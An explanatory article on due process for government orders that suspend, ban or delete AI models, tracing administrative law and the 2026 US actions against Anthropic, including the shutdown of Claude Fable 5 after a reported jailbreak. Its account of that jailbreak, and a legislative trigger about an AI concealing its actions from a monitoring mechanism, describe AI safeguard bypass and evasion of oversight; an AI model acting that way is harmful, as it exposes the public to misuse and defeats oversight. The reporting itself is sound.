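# Due Process for Irreversible Decisions about AI Systems: Suspension, Deployment Bans and Deletion

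## Decisions about AI systems and how far each can be undone

Governments and courts can order an AI developer to disable part of a model, stop offering it, keep it off the market or destroy it. Due process for such decisions covers who gets a hearing and when, what reasons the authority must give, and what a court can still correct if the order proves mistaken. The subject draws on older administrative law and became a practical concern in 2026, when the United States government used several of these powers against the AI company Anthropic.

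Procedural due process is a government's duty to follow a fair procedure when it takes something of value, such as property or a licence, from a person or company. Its core requirements are notice of the case, a chance to answer it and an impartial decision-maker. The duty covers how officials decide, so a government can meet it and still decide badly. Many orders to suspend, ban or delete AI systems come from an agency, a government body such as the US Commerce Department that applies statutes within limits set by the legislature. How much procedure an order calls for depends a good deal on whether a mistake can be undone. For AI systems, that depends first on where the model is.

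### Hosted models and released models

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) describes them as billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run their own copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with guidance from more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, while copying one only requires copying a very large file.

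The weights of a hosted model stay on servers that the developer controls. Users send requests through an app or an API (a channel by which one program calls another) and receive only the model's answers. Because every request goes through these servers, the developer can cut off access for everybody within hours, block a single group of users, or install a fix that reaches all users at once. Switching the service off does not change the weights, so the developer can switch it on again.

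Central control has gaps because cloud companies and other partners sometimes hold copies of the weights. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien et al., 2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, therefore advises developers to take particular care over such arrangements. Thieves could also obtain the weights, although no confirmed public cases were known as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

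A developer that publishes a model's weights for download can no longer shut the model down. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove the file, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already saved a copy can run it, alter it, remove its safeguards and pass it on. A suspension order against the developer does not affect those copies.

### Five decisions, from easiest to hardest to undo

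O'Brien and colleagues sorted the available measures into five groups: limits on users, limits on frequency of access, limits on capabilities, limits on types of use, and shutdown. Shutdown includes removal from the market, cutting the power, and decommissioning, which can include destroying the model's data. That grouping suits a company's emergency plan because each measure stops the model. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a taxonomy of responses to real AI incidents, likewise puts feature removal, suspension and product bans into one subcategory. For a court or an agency, the largest difference is whether the weights survive, and grouping the measures together obscures it. The table below sorts five decisions about a hosted model by how hard each is to reverse.

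| Decision | Who can order it | Lost at once | Lost with time | What can be restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting a capability, such as web browsing | European Commission | The blocked function | Customers who need that function | Nearly everything |
| Suspending access | US Commerce Department, in effect, through export rules; courts | All use of the model; services built on it stop | Customers who switch; dependent services rebuilt on a rival's model | The model itself, within hours; lost customers only in part |
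| Excluding a supplier from government contracts | US federal agencies | Present and future public contracts; some work for other contractors | Specialist staff; standing with other buyers | The right to compete; seldom a contract that a rival now holds |
| Deployment ban | European Commission; national authorities in the EU for high-risk systems | The whole market in that territory | Technical lead; staff; investors | Permission to sell a model that has aged meanwhile |
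| Deletion | Courts and some agencies | The weights | Research that depends on rerunning the model; the team that could rebuild it | Nothing of the model, if every copy is gone |

The EU's powers are the most explicit. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, may request measures against a systemic risk when its evaluation of a general-purpose model has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The same article lets it request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission says its enforcement powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026, let it back such requests with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, though its first tool of choice is technical dialogue with developers. A recall can go further than halting new sales, because Article 3 defines it to include disabling an AI system that customers already have.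 Article 83 lets national authorities restrict, prohibit or recall high-risk systems, whose uses are subject to stricter duties, even for persistent formal failings such as missing technical documents.

American law has no comparable single provision. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, reviewed existing legal powers over advanced models and concluded that full oversight would need new legislation. They found that a 1934 communications statute might allow the president to shut down servers in a national emergency, but thought its use unlikely. They rated export rules much more likely to see further use. Under those rules, the Commerce Department can send a company an is-informed letter, which tells it that it needs an export licence from that moment. If the company cannot tell its foreign users from its domestic ones,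 the letter in effect suspends access for everyone, as happened with two of Anthropic's models for 18 days in June 2026.

Exclusion from contracts is based on two procurement statutes. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, one covers Defense Department contracts, the other potentially covers all federal contracts, and both can also limit a company's role in other contractors' supply chains. The public can still use the model during an exclusion. Exclusion ranks above suspension in the table because a contract won by a competitor may not come up again for years.

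The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security direct power to order a suspension or shutdown after a serious incident. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it has not become law. It would also have the Secretary consider a graduated scheme that runs from slowing a model down to shutting it down, and includes returning to an earlier version. A company under an emergency order would have to preserve the weights, so even a complete shutdown could be reversed.

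The ranking also depends on time, and a two-year suspension may well do more lasting damage than a ban lifted after a week. O'Brien and colleagues pointed to two early withdrawals, Microsoft's chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta's science model Galactica after three days, which came before many other services depended on either. Removing a model that has been in use for a year can break customers' applications and drive those customers to a competitor, and in some industries, they warned, it may lead to deaths. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that shutting a model down also conflicts with researchers' need to repeat earlier studies on the same system. The developer can lose its technical lead as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best freely downloadable ones, so after a year-long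 ban a model could return to a market where an equally capable one is free.

### When leaving a model alone is the irreversible choice

The losses described so far all come from acting. A decision to leave a model running, or to let a developer publish its weights, can be just as final. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of published weights as spreading "internationally and irreversibly". If tests a month later show that such a model helps people make weapons, no authority can retrieve the copies people have downloaded.

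Hosted models can also do permanent harm quickly. O'Brien and colleagues gave the example of text that explains how to design a new pathogen. Once the text reaches the user, the damage may already be done, so they favoured automatic blocking where a human decision would come too late. Malicious software written with a model's help keeps spreading after the model is turned off, and deaths cannot be reversed.

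The *AI Kill Switch Act* shows how hard it is to time an emergency order. One of its triggers is unintended conduct by an AI system that has killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage. An order on that ground may prevent further harm, but only after that much has already occurred. Other triggers, such as a system concealing its actions from a monitoring mechanism, can occur before anyone is hurt, but the authority would then have weaker evidence of harm and a greater chance of being wrong. Those an order would harm are also more visible than those it would protect, because a developer can appear in court and put a figure on its losses, while nobody can name the victims of an attack that has not happened.

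### What "irreversible" means

"Irreversible" has several meanings, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has distinguished most usefully. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) began with a sense he considered unhelpful, in which every loss is irreversible because time runs one way. An afternoon spent on tennis, for example, cannot be recovered. In this sense, a day without access to a model is irreversible, and so is a day on which officials hesitate. This sense cannot justify special procedure, because it applies to every decision.

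In a more serious sense, a decision is irreversible when nobody can restore the earlier state of affairs, or can do so only at extreme cost. Sunstein treats this as a matter of degree and as one aspect of a harm's gravity. Permanence alone does not make a loss grave, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too. How grave a developer's loss of customers is depends on how many leave and what it would take to win them back.

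Sunstein's two preferred conceptions come from economics and ethics. The economic one is option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. He takes it from Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who asked whether to log a virgin redwood forest when the value of preserving it was still uncertain. Because logging can't be undone, only waiting keeps both options available. The reversible alternative deserves extra weight under three conditions that Fisher later stated: the costs and benefits are uncertain, time will reduce the uncertainty, and at least one alternative is irreversible.

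For example, suppose a hosted model is worth $1 billion if it is safe and nothing if it is dangerous. An authority thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it is dangerous, and three months of tests would settle the question. Deleting the model now would destroy $1 billion if it was safe, an expected loss of $200 million. Suspending it for three months would lose $200 million if it was safe, an expected loss of $40 million. Suspension is therefore better as long as storage costs and the expected harm from theft of the weights total less than $160 million, even though the model is probably dangerous.

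The same arithmetic can justify a suspension on thin evidence. If a model is only 1 percent likely to be dangerous, suspending it for three months has an expected cost of $198 million. Suspension is still the better choice if a dangerous model would do more than about $19.8 billion of damage in that time. The weak point is the probabilities, which the developer and the government are likely to disagree about in a real dispute.

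The ethical conception of irreversibility concerns losses that differ in kind from money. An extinct species has no true substitute, and Sunstein argues that a cash figure misdescribes the loss, although he accepts that people do, and must, make trade-offs over such things. Human deaths plainly fit this conception. Deleting a model fits it less well because a similar model will serve most commercial purposes, even though retraining would not in practice reproduce the exact weights.

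Sunstein also warned against considering the irreversible losses on only one side of a decision. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions requires spending that nobody can recover, and it may push countries towards nuclear power, which has permanent risks of its own. He writes that regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and he offers no formula beyond weighing the likelihood and size of the losses on each side. He adds that flexibility is sometimes a fault, because a firm commitment can protect a decision-maker from pressure or short-sightedness. For that reason, an authority might announce in advance which test results would lead it to suspend a model.

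### Why courts usually count on a second chance

In judicial review, a court examines whether an agency stayed within its legal powers, followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons. The court does not normally ask what it would have done in the agency's place. Review usually comes after the decision and can take months or years. A successful challenger typically wins an order that cancels the decision or sends it back to the agency. This is tolerable for most government decisions, because an agency can return a licence or refund a fine. The delay does harm, but the judgment still has a practical effect.

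The law has tools for cases where waiting would cause harm that cannot be undone. A stay pauses an order while a court reviews it. A preliminary injunction is a court's command, before final judgment, to do or stop doing something. To obtain either, a party generally has to show irreparable harm, a loss that no later judgment or payment could make good. Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, connects this requirement to option value, since a court gives something up now to freeze the situation while it learns more. Brooks (2023) similarly argues that a preliminary hearing is distinctive because the court can reconsider, and that judges should therefore weigh how far each choice keeps later choices open. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, identifies three functions of a preliminary injunction: protecting the remedies that a court may want to grant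 at the end, previewing the final decision, and speeding it up.

This design fails if a model is deleted or its weights are published before review. A court cannot restore a deleted model if it later sides with the developer, or recall published weights if it later sides with the government. Even a freeze is less neutral than it sounds, because it leaves a model already in use running, with whatever danger it carries, and prevents the public from using a model that is awaiting release.

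Officials, too, find it harder to change course as time passes. Sunstein recounts a 1989 argument about environmental assessments by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge. Breyer argued that administrators are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than one they have just begun, so correct information may change nothing if it arrives late. An agency is in much the same position if it receives the developer's evidence after it has announced that a model is dangerous and customers have moved elsewhere.

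## When the government must hear the developer before it acts

A developer's evidence is most useful before officials have committed themselves, but waiting for it takes time they may not have. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take a person's liberty or property without due process of law. Courts read it to require notice and a chance to answer before the government acts, unless officials have a strong reason to hold the hearing afterwards. The hearing can be modest. In several of the cases below, the government would have met its duty by sharing its evidence with the other side and reading a written reply.

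### The three factors in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

American courts decide how much procedure the government owes, and when, using a test from a dispute over disability benefits. George Eldridge began receiving benefits in 1968. In 1972 a state agency reviewed his condition, told him it had provisionally found him no longer disabled, and let him respond in writing. He disputed the finding, but the payments stopped, and he could get an oral hearing only afterwards. Eldridge argued that the hearing had to come first, as the Supreme Court had required for welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

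Writing for the majority in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, Powell (1976) rejected this argument and set out three factors for courts to weigh. One is the private interest at stake, including how badly a mistake would hurt and for how long. Powell considered Eldridge's interest weaker than a welfare recipient's because disability benefits do not depend on financial need and anyone who won the later hearing would receive back pay. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that the Eldridges had meanwhile lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession. A developer suspended before a hearing could similarly lose customers while it waits.

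Courts also consider the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and the probable value of an extra safeguard. Even if an agency is often wrong, a hearing helps only if the affected party can tell the agency something new. Powell thought an oral hearing would add little in disability cases, which usually depend on written medical reports. Disputes about AI systems may well be different, because the developer often knows far more than the agency about how a model works and who can control it.

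The remaining factor is the government's interest, including the money and staff time that more procedure would take. In Eldridge's case, the main costs were the hearings and payments to people who turned out to be ineligible. With a dangerous model, the biggest drawback of more procedure is likely to be the harm the model does during the delay, so the interests of its possible victims count on the government's side. The test is less clear about how to weigh the interests of customers who depend on the model, since they are neither the government nor the party facing the order.

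### The test as arithmetic

A simple inequality captures most of this. An extra safeguard is worth having when

Δp × L > C

where Δp is the fall in the chance of a mistaken order, L is the loss a mistaken order would cause, and C is the full cost of the safeguard, including any harm during the delay.

Suppose an agency wants to suspend a hosted model and must decide whether to give the developer 48 hours to reply in writing first. A mistaken suspension would take three weeks to reverse and cost the developer and its customers $300 million. The agency is wrong in 20 percent of such cases without a reply and 12 percent with one. The reply is therefore worth 0.08 × $300 million, or $24 million.

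Reading and assessing the reply costs $1 million. The delay would also let a dangerous model run for two more days. If the model is dangerous in 80 percent of cases, and a dangerous one does $5 million of harm a day on average, the delay costs 0.8 × 2 × $5 million, or $8 million. The total of $9 million is well below $24 million, so the agency should hear the developer first.

Waiting for the developer's reply is no longer worthwhile once a dangerous model's expected harm exceeds about $14.4 million a day. A 1 percent daily chance of an attack that causes $10 billion of damage is an expected harm of $100 million a day, which raises the cost of waiting to $161 million. Even then, the agency may not need to suspend the whole model. If the developer can remove 90 percent of the danger by blocking the dangerous function for 48 hours, at a cost of $2 million, waiting costs $19 million in total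 and is worthwhile again.

Much also depends on how soon a later hearing would come. If the agency suspended the model at once but ruled on the developer's reply within 48 hours, a mistaken suspension might cost $40 million instead of $300 million, and getting the reply beforehand would be worth only $3.2 million. Since the agency has to read the reply either way, waiting for it would make sense only if a dangerous model did less than $2 million of harm a day. For deletion, by contrast, L is the model's entire value, and waiting poses little danger once the model is switched off and its weights are in secure storage.

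As with the earlier option-value example, nobody has reliable figures to put into the inequality. C should also include the risk that a misleading reply persuades an agency not to issue a correct order. Jerry Mashaw's *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* made the more basic objection that the Court had concentrated on questions of technique and neglected questions of value. A hearing can matter for reasons other than accuracy, such as respect for the person affected, though that reason is weaker for a company than for Eldridge. In both cases, having to put their case to the other side also makes it harder for officials to disguise a punishment as a technical judgment.

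### When the state may act first

The classic case on emergency action is *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908). City inspectors wanted to destroy 47 barrels of poultry they considered rotten. The warehouse company refused to hand them over, so the city blocked its deliveries, and the company went to court to demand a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the city did not have to hold a hearing before destroying the food, because rotten food could sicken or kill people and the owner could sue afterwards. In that lawsuit, the inspectors' opinion would not be binding, and they would have to convince a jury that the food had been unfit to eat.

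In later cases, the Court looked more closely at how soon a hearing must follow the government's action. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York racing officials suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The Court allowed them to suspend him before a full hearing because the test gave them a sound reason and he had already told investigators his side. But state law set no deadline for the full hearing and gave officials up to 30 days after it to decide. The Court held that this violated due process because a trainer could serve the whole suspension before learning whether it was justified.

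In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court let the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, suspend a bank president without a prior hearing after a grand jury indicted him for a felony. The statute guaranteed a hearing within 30 days of a request and a decision within another 60. The Court found this 90-day delay acceptable after weighing the harm it caused, the government's reasons for it and the likelihood of a mistake. It relied heavily on the indictment, because an independent body had already found probable cause. By the same reasoning, an agency that suspends a model after an outside laboratory finds a dangerous capability would have a stronger case for acting before a hearing than one that relies on its own officials' suspicions.

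In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that James Good should have had notice and a hearing before the federal government seized his house in Hawaii, because the seizure was not urgent. Police had found marijuana there more than four years earlier. The government seized the house without warning Good, after a magistrate who had heard only the government's side approved the seizure. A house cannot be moved, and the government could have used a court order or a public notice of its claim to prevent a sale. To seize the house before a hearing, it had to show that such milder measures would not work.

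### From rotten poultry to model weights

A developer could easily borrow the cold-storage company's argument. The company said its poultry would stay in the same condition for three months in cold storage, so the city had plenty of time for a hearing. The Court replied that somebody would have to guard the barrels, which would cost money and might fail anyway. It left the choice of whether to require a hearing first largely to the legislature.

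The 1908 reasoning applies quite well to switching a model off, because a dangerous model in public use, like rotten food on sale, can injure people before a hearing ends. It applies much less well to destroying the weights. Once the model is off, the remaining danger is that somebody steals it or secretly runs it, and storing an offline copy securely costs little compared with developing a leading model. The Court's doubts about guards still partly apply, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed.

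People who had seen and smelled the poultry could describe it to a jury, but experts may need to run a model to find out whether it has a particular dangerous capability. Deleting the model would therefore destroy the best evidence for both sides. A jury could also award the poultry's market price, but there is no comparable market for the weights of a leading model.

After *James Daniel Good*, a court would probably ask why storing the weights securely was not enough. An agency might be able to justify immediate deletion if intruders were already inside the developer's network and nobody could move the weights to safety in time. Outside such cases, the 1908 decision strongly supports immediate suspension but offers little support for immediate deletion.

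### National security and the right to see the evidence

Governments will probably cite national security to defend orders against AI developers, and US officials have often argued that it excuses them from holding a hearing first. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected that argument on 18 August 2026 in a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for vehicles. The Defense Department had put Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which made it ineligible for certain federal contracts, grants and loans. Hesai could see the unclassified evidence only after the decision was final.

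In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026), writing for the court, first had to identify an interest that the Constitution protects. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, damage to a company's reputation is enough only if the government also removes a legal right, or if the damage broadly shuts the company out of its trade. The doctrine comes from a 1971 case in which a police chief posted notices in a town's liquor shops forbidding sales to a particular woman. The notices disgraced her and also changed what she could lawfully buy. Hesai had similarly lost the right to compete for some government work on the same terms as other companies. It did not have to name a particular contract it wanted.

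On the hearing itself, Garcia followed two cases about terrorist designations. In the first, from 2001, two organisations challenged the State Department for designating them together as a foreign terrorist organisation. The D.C. Circuit held that once the secretary of state had reached a tentative decision, she had to notify them, disclose the unclassified material and let them respond, at least in writing. She could withhold classified information, but she could postpone the other steps only by showing a specific need. In the second, from 2010, a group seeking removal from the list had submitted its own evidence but did not see the unclassified case against it until the decision was final. The court found this process inadequate because the group had no chance to rebut the government's evidence.

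*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) extended these requirements to a business deal. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four companies that planned wind farms in Oregon, some near a Navy training area. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign acquisitions for security risks. Ralls had sent the committee documents and met its officials, but never saw the unclassified evidence behind the order. The D.C. Circuit held that this violated due process, even though the order came from the president. *Ralls* may be the closest precedent for a developer facing a suspension or deployment ban. The ruling protected property the company already owned, so Ralls did not need to prove damage to its reputation.

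The Defense Department did give a specific reason for not warning Hesai. A company that was warned might hide its ties to a foreign government by selling assets or disguising its ownership. The department cited *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), in which the Supreme Court let officials seize a yacht without notice because someone could have moved, destroyed or hidden it. Garcia accepted that a risk of evasion can justify acting without notice, but found no reason to expect evasion from Hesai in particular. The company's shares traded publicly, and it had known of the department's interest since the department first listed it in January 2024.

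The department also called the error harmless, because Hesai had not said what evidence it would have submitted or how that might have changed the result. Garcia replied that Hesai had been unable to respond to the department's evidence and shape its arguments accordingly. When an agency skips a required procedure altogether, any uncertainty about the effect counts against the agency. But the court kept Hesai on the list while it sent the matter back for a proper procedure, as it had done in both terrorism cases. A developer could likewise win on procedure and remain suspended while the agency starts again.

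### How the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

Nine days later, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on *Hesai* in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a good relationship with Anthropic until early 2026. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic had received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million.

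The dispute began that autumn, when the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude unsafe for both, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He did not suggest at the meeting that the model was insecure.

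Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies such as the Defense Department would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also forbade military contractors, suppliers and partners to do any business with Anthropic, and called the decision final.

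The written justification came one business day after the announcements. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, set out the risk in a four-page memorandum dated Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Anthropic received a letter that put the designation into effect immediately and allowed 30 days to appeal to the department. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing contract terms. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued on 9 March.

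### The mistake that a reply could have corrected

Using the three *Mathews* factors, Judge Lin found that Anthropic had a significant protected interest. The government had officially labelled it an "adversary" and removed its right to compete for federal work or deal with defence contractors. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The government replied that the company's revenue had grown between April and June, but Lin gave this little weight because her preliminary injunction had blocked the measures since 26 March. She judged the orders by what they required, so it did not matter that some agencies had been slow to comply.

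The risk of error was unusually easy to see. Michael had written that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He described the model as a "black box controlled by a hostile party" and warned that it could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. These fears might have been reasonable about a model running on Anthropic's own servers. But Anthropic submitted evidence, undisputed by the government, that it could not reach the copies on the department's systems, see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. It also could not update Claude remotely the way a software company updates an app. A new version had to replace the old one entirely, and the department and outside cloud companies tested each version before use.

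Anthropic's engineers could have explained all this in a short letter. In court, the government soon changed its position. In his declaration of 17 March, Michael still said that the company's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or switch off Claude around a military operation. In his next, a week later, he discussed only the danger of future updates. By the final judgment, the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models and was relying instead on its own distrust of the company.

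But a reply might not have changed the decision. Judge Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that its security reasons appeared to be a pretext. If so, Hegseth might have ignored even a perfect technical explanation. *Hesai* avoided this problem by not requiring the company to show that its evidence would have succeeded. A reply before the decision would still have been useful, because Hegseth would have had to answer the technical point or leave it unanswered in the record for a court to see.

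### The government's defence of acting first

The government argued that Anthropic could have asked the department to reconsider, challenged the designation in court or sued for breach of contract. Judge Lin held that later remedies are enough only if there is a strong reason for skipping a prior hearing, and she found none. Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement did not provide even a later hearing within the agencies.

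Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February did not count as notice either. He told Anthropic that the government disliked its contract terms and what might happen if the company refused. He did not say that officials believed Anthropic could sabotage Claude remotely, so the company had no reason to explain that it couldn't. Knowing the facts behind a penalty helps a company correct a mistake much more than a warning of the penalty does.

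The government also pointed out that the procurement statute allows it to limit what it discloses about a designation. Lin accepted that officials can often use the statute without a prior hearing. But obeying a statute does not excuse them from the Constitution, and nothing indicated that sensitive information had prevented them from notifying Anthropic. They had filed the entire administrative record on the court's public docket.

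The remaining fear was sabotage in a future version of Claude. The department decides when to install new versions, so it could have declined one while it heard from Anthropic. It had also identified no problem in the version it was already using. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which makes the claim of urgency even harder to accept. Waiting 48 hours for a reply would have used just over 1 percent of that time.

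The remedy was stronger than in *Hesai*. Lin cancelled the designation and permanently barred the agencies that had acted against Anthropic from enforcing the measures, because she found serious errors of substance as well as procedure. For instance, the statute covers covert sabotage by an adversary, and she found no basis for suspecting Anthropic of planning any. She did not require the department to keep buying Claude, and an agency can still choose another supplier by ordinary means. The government had to give Anthropic a hearing first because it publicly branded the company a security risk and excluded it from future work.

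### What counts as real urgency

Judge Lin gave the example of a suspected terrorist group that could empty its bank accounts if it learned of a coming freeze. Notice would defeat the purpose of that order, as with the yacht. Rotten food is urgent because somebody may eat it before the hearing is over. The D.C. Circuit has also allowed the government to close a foreign mission without a prior hearing, because international relations can change quickly and dangerously. In each case, officials could point to something likely to go wrong in the time a hearing would take.

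If criminals are using a model to break into hospital networks, the government could plainly act before hearing the developer, at least to block the function they rely on. In many cases it could also do so when a developer plans to publish the weights of a dangerous model, because notice of a coming ban could prompt the developer to publish early. An order that freezes publication for a few days, with a hearing during the freeze, prevents this and places a fairly small burden on the developer. Concern about a future model is much less urgent if the model cannot enter service without the government's approval.

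This standard gives officials some room to act on a new danger before the evidence is clear, because they have to show why they could not wait but need not prove that the model is dangerous. The first signs that a model can help build a biological weapon may be ambiguous, and an agency that waits for clear proof may wait too long. A court will usually examine the officials' reasons only after they have acted, so an emergency order made in good faith can take effect at once. The prospect of losing in court may still make a cautious official hesitate.

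### Foreign and hostile firms

Judge Lin limited her ruling to a domestic company with a large federal business. She expected many supply-chain designations to be lawful without a prior hearing because the matter was urgent, the target was a foreign actor without due process rights, or the target was a hostile party that did little federal contracting. She did not say how much of a connection to the United States a foreign company needs to have those rights.

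Foreign ownership alone does not remove the right to a hearing. Hesai is a Chinese company with an American subsidiary, and Garcia treated both as entitled to due process. In the 2001 terrorism case, the D.C. Circuit gave weight to the organisations' presence and property in the United States. A foreign AI developer with an American office, staff and paying customers would therefore have a reasonable claim to a hearing, while a laboratory whose only link to the country is that Americans download its weights would have a much weaker one.

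"Hostile" is the harder category, because Michael had used that word about Anthropic. If an agency could avoid a hearing just by calling a company hostile, the companies most in need of a hearing would lose it. Lin did not say what evidence of hostility an agency would need. She also seems to reason that hostile firms have few federal contracts to lose. That reasoning makes sense for an exclusion from procurement but not for a suspension, which can destroy a company's private business even if it has never sold to the government.

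Higher courts may still change these rules. On 2 April, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was expected to challenge the final judgment as well. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database entry, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), lists the Ninth Circuit case as ongoing in October. Its summary, dated 19 October, mentions no separate appeal of the August judgment, though about a week remained of the usual 60-day limit. On 25 September, five weeks after deciding *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit found no due process violation in the parallel designation of Anthropic under a different statute.

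## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Pentagon's designation hurt Anthropic's business with the government but left its models available to the public. Three months later, on 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an is-informed letter, and Anthropic responded within hours by switching off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The Commerce Department withdrew the order 18 days later. It had acted under a statute that exempts it from most of the ordinary rules on hearings, reasons and judicial review, so the case gives a good idea of how much due process an emergency order provides when the law requires very little.

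### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was the public version, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like hacking.

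The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5 before its release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had approved the launch. Any such approval was informal. The testing was voluntary, and Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) noted that an executive order on AI testing from earlier that month had deliberately avoided a licensing system.

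On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards (a jailbreak). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) gives the fullest account of the next day. Senior officials met in the morning and asked to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at about noon. According to Anthropic's side, he was on the phone within 75 minutes. He then had three calls with about half a dozen officials, including Bessent, Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., roughly four hours after the calls began.

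The two sides disagree about what happened in those hours. A senior White House official said the administration had been "begging" Anthropic to work with it and had used export controls only as a last resort. A person close to the company said officials simply set a 90-minute deadline for taking the models down and gave no details of the threat. In both accounts, officials wanted Fable 5 offline that day and Amodei did not promise to withdraw it. The officials said he asked for more time and information. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, later described this as a refusal to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's side denies ever refusing to fix anything.

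The letter covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not identify them in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising that the letter would take the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### A grave flaw or a narrow one

Administration officials told Fox Business, for *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround in Fable 5 that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos. The government considered this serious because it would let anybody with an account use abilities that Anthropic itself had considered too dangerous to release widely. A White House official said the administration had checked Amazon's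 findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had "proof". Officials had also heard Amodei compare the dangers of his company's technology to a nuclear bomb, and they could not understand why he would leave a model running with a known security flaw.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order. The company said the technique had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It distinguished a narrow jailbreak, which unblocks one kind of behaviour, from a universal one, which unblocks a wide range of hacking abilities. No tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

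Anthropic later supported this with a comparison in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also disclosed that Fable 5 had in one case written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, a fact its first statement had left out. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison is good evidence about what Amazon's researchers obtained, but weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker could have obtained with more effort. It was also not independent, since Anthropic was testing its own product.

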